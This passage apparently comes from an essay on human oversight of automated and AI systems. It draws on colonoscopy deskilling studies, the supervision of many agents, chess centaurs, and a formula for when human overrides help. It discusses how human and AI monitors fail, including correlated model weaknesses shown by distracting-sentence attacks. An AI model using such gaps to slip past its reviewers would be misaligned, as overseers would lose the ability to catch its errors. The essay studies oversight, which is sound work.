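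Experiments broadly support the conundrum. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that higher degrees of automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, calculated for each experiment on a scale from −1 to +1, averaged +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown.

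The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. The correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. A likely reason is that people who have to choose an action must keep track of the situation. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, find the selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Evidence from driving is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with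 an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

If the distinction between understanding and choosing holds for AI, a tool that comments on a doctor's plan should harm the reserve less than an agent that makes the plan and carries it out. With the tool, the doctor still has to make the decision and so keeps using the relevant knowledge.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

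Evidence on whether AI use erodes professional skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

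The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, and more of them were men, but the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas detected per examination barely changed, which suggests that the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that a difference could easily have gone undetected. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning,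 found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three periods and 5,013 examinations. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
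|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The before and after figures didn't differ significantly in either group. But the less experienced doctors had many more months of colonoscopy practice by the last period, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any.

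Other results are also reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* comments on a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who started with AI did better in later examinations.

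Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. Lost attention would explain a decline within three months better than lost skill would, since doctors who expect the screen to mark growths may search less thoroughly.

A temporary loss would still matter, because people serving as a reserve have to take over while they are used to the AI, not after months without it. The Polish doctors were closer to the first situation. They did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so if the decline was real, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it.

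### Checking a model's work

Checking an answer that is already on the screen is a different job from taking over after a breakdown. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors interpreted chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The doctors were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether they thought the advice came from an AI or from a human expert. This weakness therefore doesn't seem specific to advice from machines, but machines can give advice far more often.

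Liu and colleagues describe another experiment, with 199 participants, in which people were less likely to accept AI recommendations uncritically when the interface made them think harder about each one. People also liked those interfaces less, so a company that measures user satisfaction would probably remove them.

There is less evidence on people supervising agents. Liu and colleagues note that most studies measure how well people work with an AI tool, not how well they recover when it fails. In one study of 5,172 customer-support workers, access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, but the most skilled workers gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. These results don't show how the workers would do on a day without the assistant.

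Princeton's reliability tracker suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for tools such as coding assistants, because people review the output, while customer-service agents that act alone need much more. The distinction is useful, but it depends on effective review. A programmer who has approved 200 correct changes in a row may struggle to stay alert for an error, much like Bainbridge's operator monitoring a system that rarely fails.

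### Why general systems may strain the reserve more

A capable general-purpose agent asks for help less often than a narrow program, so its supervisors get less practice and the company has a reason to employ fewer of them. Agents also often can't predict which tasks they will fail, so they sometimes don't ask for help when they need it.

The cases that still reach people are harder. Suppose a claims office receives 90 simple claims and 10 difficult ones a day. A rule-based program that handles the simple claims leaves staff with the 10 difficult ones. An agent that also handles eight of those leaves staff with two, probably the strangest. New employees used to learn the work on the simple claims, and experienced ones kept their judgement sharp on the difficult ones. With the agent, both groups see only those two claims a day.

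A general-purpose agent's breadth also makes it harder to supervise. The supervisor of a boiler needs to understand boilers, but an agent might handle contracts in the morning and customs forms in the afternoon, and few people can take over both.

General-purpose AI could also make the supervisor's job easier. It might raise fewer irrelevant alarms, and it could summarise what has happened so far, which might shorten the half hour that Bainbridge's operators needed to understand the situation. But the system that made the mistake would also write the summary, so the summary may repeat it.

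### One supervisor and 40 agents

Suppose one supervisor looks after 40 agents that process orders. Each agent needs help about once every four hours, and each call takes three minutes. The supervisor then gets 10 calls an hour and is busy half the time, which looks manageable.

A payment company changes its system without notice, and 10 AI agents ask for help at once. The agents all use the same payment company and probably the same model, so one change can affect many of them together. If they needed help independently of each other, the chance of finding 10 or more in difficulty at any given moment would be less than one in 10 billion, and a planner who assumed independence would ignore the possibility.

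Suppose the unfamiliar calls take 10 minutes each, and supervisors answer them before any others.

| Supervisors | Share of time busy on an ordinary day | Average wait in the disturbance | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 10% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The lone supervisor also has to answer ordinary calls from the other 30 agents, so clearing all the work takes about two hours and 40 minutes. This is saturation, which Waymo's remote staff approached when traffic lights went out in San Francisco.

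A good supervisor would notice after a call or two that the problems had a common cause. If the software let her send one answer to every affected agent, the queue might clear in 15 minutes. But if that answer were wrong, all 10 agents would act on it.

The queue is at least visible. If only six of the 10 agents recognise the problem, the other four keep processing orders incorrectly, yet waiting times make the day look better because the longest wait falls from 90 minutes to 50.

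### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for fading skill is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Some of the harm from working without AI falls on the people being served, such as patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the same gain held in ordinary use, a clinic that did one in 10 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. Later studies have found smaller benefits from AI, which would mean fewer additional missed adenomas.

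Simulators avoid that drawback, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies by giving people rare problems that the trainer knew about but they didn't. The benefit may not last. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of workplace resilience training, which aims to help people cope with pressure rather than maintain technical skills. Its effect was small soon after training (0.26 standard deviations) and almost zero at later follow-up (0.07). If the benefits of Bainbridge's training fade in the same way, people would need to repeat it. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, although their managers are the least likely to see a reason to pay for it.

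With slack staffing, the five supervisors in the example keep every wait to 10 minutes, but on an ordinary day they are idle 90% of the time, and idle people lose skill and attention. It may be better to have them do some of the orders by hand and put these aside when the agents need help. They would be slower than the agents, but they would stay in practice and notice changes such as the new payment system themselves. Several teams could also share a reserve, as long as the same disturbance didn't hit all of them. Having enough people isn't sufficient, though, because a team can look well coordinated while every difficult case ends up with the same specialist, as Liu and colleagues warn.

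A safe stopping state gives people more time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which it often is for an agent that hasn't yet sent a payment. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and an agent that has booked a customer's flight but not the hotel is somewhere in between. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. After a stop, someone also needs the authority and knowledge to restart the work, or the queue grows.

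Brooks proposes limiting where a system operates so that it encounters fewer surprises. This reduces the need for people in reserve but gives up some of the breadth that made the system attractive.

The cheapest reserve may be another AI model, which doesn't get bored and can run in as many copies as a disturbance requires. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and a second model catches 90% of them, leaving one. If the two models share the weaknesses behind half of the errors, the second model catches none of that half and 90% of the rest, leaving between five and six. Models that learn from similar data are likely to share weaknesses. In the CatAttack tests, for example, distracting sentences that misled one model also misled another. A model from a different developer may help, but it's hard to know how much without testing both on the same failures. A second model would also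 take over the easier calls, leaving the human supervisor with even fewer and harder ones.

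## Chess teams and the value of human override

Even an alert, skilled and fully staffed reserve is worth paying for only if its interventions improve the result. A person who steps in may correct an error or introduce one. Chess has an unusually long record of which happens more often, because some events have let players use computers since 1998.

### From León to New Hampshire

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each using a PC with a chess program of his choice. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the programs guarded against short-term blunders and left the players free to plan. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary fast games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, and he concluded that the machine had cancelled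 his advantage in calculation.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Players call a human-computer team a centaur and a chess program an engine. Two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes the last engine playing without human help as "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a lesser machine.

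The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1,685 and 1,398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague.

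They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and usually narrowed each decision to three moves or fewer, chosen from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the promising ones. In the decisive game they rejected a move that nearly every engine ranked first in favor of one that disrupted what they thought was Dobrov's only plan.

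Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The economist Tyler Cowen took freestyle chess as a model for work in *Average Is Over* (2013). He expected people who work well with machines to prosper, even when they aren't the best at the underlying task.

The final lasted only four games, which is little evidence for a general law. "Weak human" is also misleading, because both men were expert at using chess engines even though they were weak at chess. Stephen had tried out the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games on Playchess, and both men knew in detail how each engine misjudged certain positions.

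### How the advantage shrank

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by engines playing alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as Stockfish 4, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. This may mean that the best teams found the strongest move more often than engines did but sometimes made bigger mistakes.

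By 2014, teams had only a small lead over unaided engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a 30-player event in which teams had played 96 games against unaided engines after 18 of 29 rounds. Teams won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. The lead could be partly luck, and it depended on the opponent. Teams won four games, lost four and drew 22 against a private engine that two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on very powerful hardware, so the whole lead came from games against other engines. A team also won the tournament (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

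Nickel, who directed the event, listed what people could still add. They could compare engines that disagreed, choose between moves the engines rated equal, and decide which lines deserved more computing time. But people also lost time operating the software, made clerical mistakes and misread the output. In one game between two teams, Erdogan Günes had a winning move that several engines scored as a draw, and he trusted the engines. His opponent noticed how strong the move was while Günes was still thinking. In later tests, one engine took 80 minutes to detect any advantage in the move and another took three minutes.

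Two experiments that summer were inconclusive, though they are sometimes cited as proof that people add nothing. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the old engine Rybka 3, lost a game to Stockfish 5, according to the game record in ZirconiumX's thread *GM and Rybka vs. Stockfish*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, then lost to Stockfish ½–1½ with the same help, as the Chessprogramming wiki records. Chess.com's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* puts Rybka about 200 rating points below Stockfish. An engine that much weaker would be expected to score about half a point in two games on its own, which is what Nakamura scored with it. That fits the view that he added nothing, but two games are too few to establish it, and his computer was also much slower than Stockfish's. A proper test would run the same engine on the same hardware with and without a person.

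### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, opponents send each other moves over months or years, so a person has plenty of time to improve on an engine's moves. The international federation (ICCF) allows engines. The draw rates for the first 32 world championship finals come from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the rate for the last final is calculated from the ICCF's report.

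| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

The last two figures make the game look more competitive than it was. A single player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final (*32nd ICCF WC statistics*). In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other 16 players drew all 120 games among themselves, and ten people shared the title. Tani (2026) reported with regret in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that by August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games and drawn every one. The federation's players have begun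 testing a new scoring system that distinguishes one draw from another (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, doesn't accept that his computers won it for him. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says his new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired and directed", and that engines are still poor at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. His games give this some support. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move that at first glance seemed to lose a piece.

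But Edwards also provides evidence for the other side. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that engines based on neural networks have since changed everything. He won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing one pawn. He believed he could force the next step too, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

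High draw rates show that any contribution from the person rarely changes the result, because the opposing engine makes almost no mistakes to punish. They don't prove that the person contributes nothing. These players also seem to do little harm, but chess is more forgiving than most jobs. Several moves often preserve the draw, so an inferior choice may not change the result.

### When an override pays

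The value of a person who reviews a machine's answers depends on three rates. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then

net gain = *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term measures the errors corrected, and the second measures the right answers changed to wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors (*d* = 0.6) and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones (*f* = 0.05).

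| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | +80 |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | −37 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 50 | −47 |

The reviewer breaks even when the error rate *e* equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), about 7.7% here. Review adds 1.5 percentage points of accuracy at an error rate of 10% but removes 3.7 points at 2%, even though the reviewer is equally good in both cases. To break even at 2%, the reviewer could spoil no more than about one right answer in 80.

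This is probably roughly what happened to centaurs. If anything, the formula overstates how much a human reviewer adds to a very good machine, because it holds *d* constant. The errors that remain after several rounds of improvement are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see.

Reviewing fewer cases can restore the gain. Suppose the machine with a 2% error rate flags 100 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and those 100 include 10 of its 20 errors. A reviewer who checks only those answers corrects six errors and spoils four or five right answers. If the flags were no better than chance, the 100 answers would contain two errors and the reviewer would do more harm than good. Selective review therefore works only if the machine's confidence scores reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, which the agents' scores in the Princeton study mostly failed to do.

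The formula also treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose one in 20 of the machine's errors does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. In 1,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, the machine makes 19 ordinary errors, each doing 1 unit of harm, and one disaster that does 100. A reviewer who catches 60% of both prevents 11.4 + 60 = 71.4 units on average. Spoiling 49 right answers adds 49 units, so review now reduces harm by 22.4 units, even though it still lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. With these rates, review reduces total harm once a disaster does more than about 63 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

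That argument justifies keeping a person in some very reliable systems only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that the reviewer catches disasters as often as small mistakes. If the reviewer catches only 30% of disasters, the saving falls to 41.4 units and review does net harm. The second is that the reviewer never causes a disaster, but someone who steers a car out of its lane to avoid a shadow can do as much damage as a machine that fails to see a truck. If one wrong override in 100 is a disaster, the cost of wrong overrides roughly doubles to 97.5 units, and review again does net harm.

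### Judges, doctors and 106 experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The formula predicts roughly this, because a reviewer who is worse at the task than the machine usually introduces more errors than they correct.

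The human-AI combinations did worse mainly on decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast, and better on tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments tested such tasks. Most of the experiments also predate chatbots, and the AI typically gave only a recommendation.

Bail hearings provide evidence from real decisions. In some American courts, an algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested if released, and the judge may depart from its recommendation. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) had to estimate how well judges' overrides worked. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.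 The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and react less to dramatic details.

A court could use this finding to allow overrides only by judges whose overrides improve on the score, but it would need a record of each judge's overrides and their outcomes. An average across all judges would have hidden the 10% whose overrides help.

Doctors have also gained less from language models than the models' scores would suggest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had to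 decide what to ask the chatbot, not whether to override a finished answer, while the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4's solo attempt. Part of the gap therefore reflects skill with the tool, as it did for the grandmasters who lost to Cramton and Stephen.

*GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), a second trial by much the same group, found more benefit from pairing doctors with AI. The 92 doctors in the trial decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. The model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor made little difference to the model's performance.

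People can also contribute without a veto over the machine. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a fixed rule to merge independent diagnoses from doctors and language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, apparently because people and models tend to miss different things. Because a fixed rule combines the answers, people cannot overrule the machine too often. But a person must still fully answer every case, which removes most of the saving in labour.

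### The professor with a broken leg

The standard defence of human override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who was otherwise a critic of expert judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he argued that simple statistical formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians do, but he also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula even though one would settle the outcome.

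But people often mistake ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make so many that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The judges who overreacted to dramatic details seem to have made this mistake.

Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg. A language model accepts anything a person can write down, and a current model would almost certainly change its prediction if told about the leg. General-purpose AI therefore removes much of the advantage that Meehl attributed to people, at least for facts already in the record.

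Many such facts never reach the record. A nurse may notice that a patient who reports no pain winces on standing up, or a loan officer may know that the applicant's employer closed yesterday. Giving the model more documents, cameras and messages would leave fewer of these facts out, although people will object to some of that recording. The person also has to recognise that a fact matters before passing it on, and many participants in the Oxford study of medical chatbots failed to recognise this.

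A model given a fact may also weigh it badly. On the script concordance questions, the models overreacted to new details, much as the clinicians found too many exceptions.

An organisation can make overrides less risky by having the person give the model the missing fact and ask again. If the answer changes, the two agree. If it doesn't, the person has a specific reason to doubt the model, and the organisation has a written record to check later. This works only when there is time for a second answer.

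### Where the analogy with chess breaks

In 2018 the writer Gwern Branwen argued from the example of games that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, because people soon become "only a liability" (quoted in avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). In chess the combination lasted a little longer. Teams were ahead of engines in 2005 and probably still slightly ahead in 2014, and in 2017 Edwards was finding moves that the engines missed. One reply in the same discussion objects that nobody can generalise so easily from games with full information and limited options. That objection is reasonable, though some features of chess matter more than others.

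The rules of chess stay fixed, so an engine's training never goes out of date. In most work the conditions change, and an error rate measured last month may not hold today. A machine might err on 2% of ordinary cases but 30% after a supplier changes its forms. The reviewer in the earlier example would then lower accuracy by 3.7 points on ordinary days and raise it by 14.5 points on disrupted ones. If the reviewer checks everything every day, review improves overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of days are disrupted. Reviewing only on disrupted days improves accuracy however rare they are, but someone has to notice the disruption.

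Both chess players can also see the whole board, so the person can't know about a broken leg that the engine doesn't. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards. But hidden information alone doesn't protect the human role, and programs have since beaten professionals at poker too. The value of the human role depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacks. In this respect, a remote operator who sees only the pictures the car sends is more like a chess player than a nurse at the bedside.

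Chess players found out that their interventions had stopped helping because every game ends with an undisputed result. A bail judge, by contrast, never learns what jailed defendants would have done if released, and a doctor may never hear what became of a patient. In such jobs, people can keep making harmful overrides for years, or a company can remove people whose overrides were useful. Some overrides aren't about accuracy. A manager who refunds a customer against the system's advice may want the company to be generous, and an error rate can't settle whether that is right.

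Finally, an engine can play itself millions of times, so its developers can reduce its errors as far as their computing budget allows. Developers can generate patients or road accidents that way only in simulators, which leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. The human contribution is therefore likely to fade first in work that resembles chess, such as writing code to pass a fixed set of tests. It may not vanish even there. Go has fixed rules, full information, a clear result and unlimited self-play, yet the Go engine KataGo still misjudged rings of stones that an amateur can learn to recognise. A person working with KataGo who knew about this flaw could have usefully overridden it, but only after somebody else had found the flaw.
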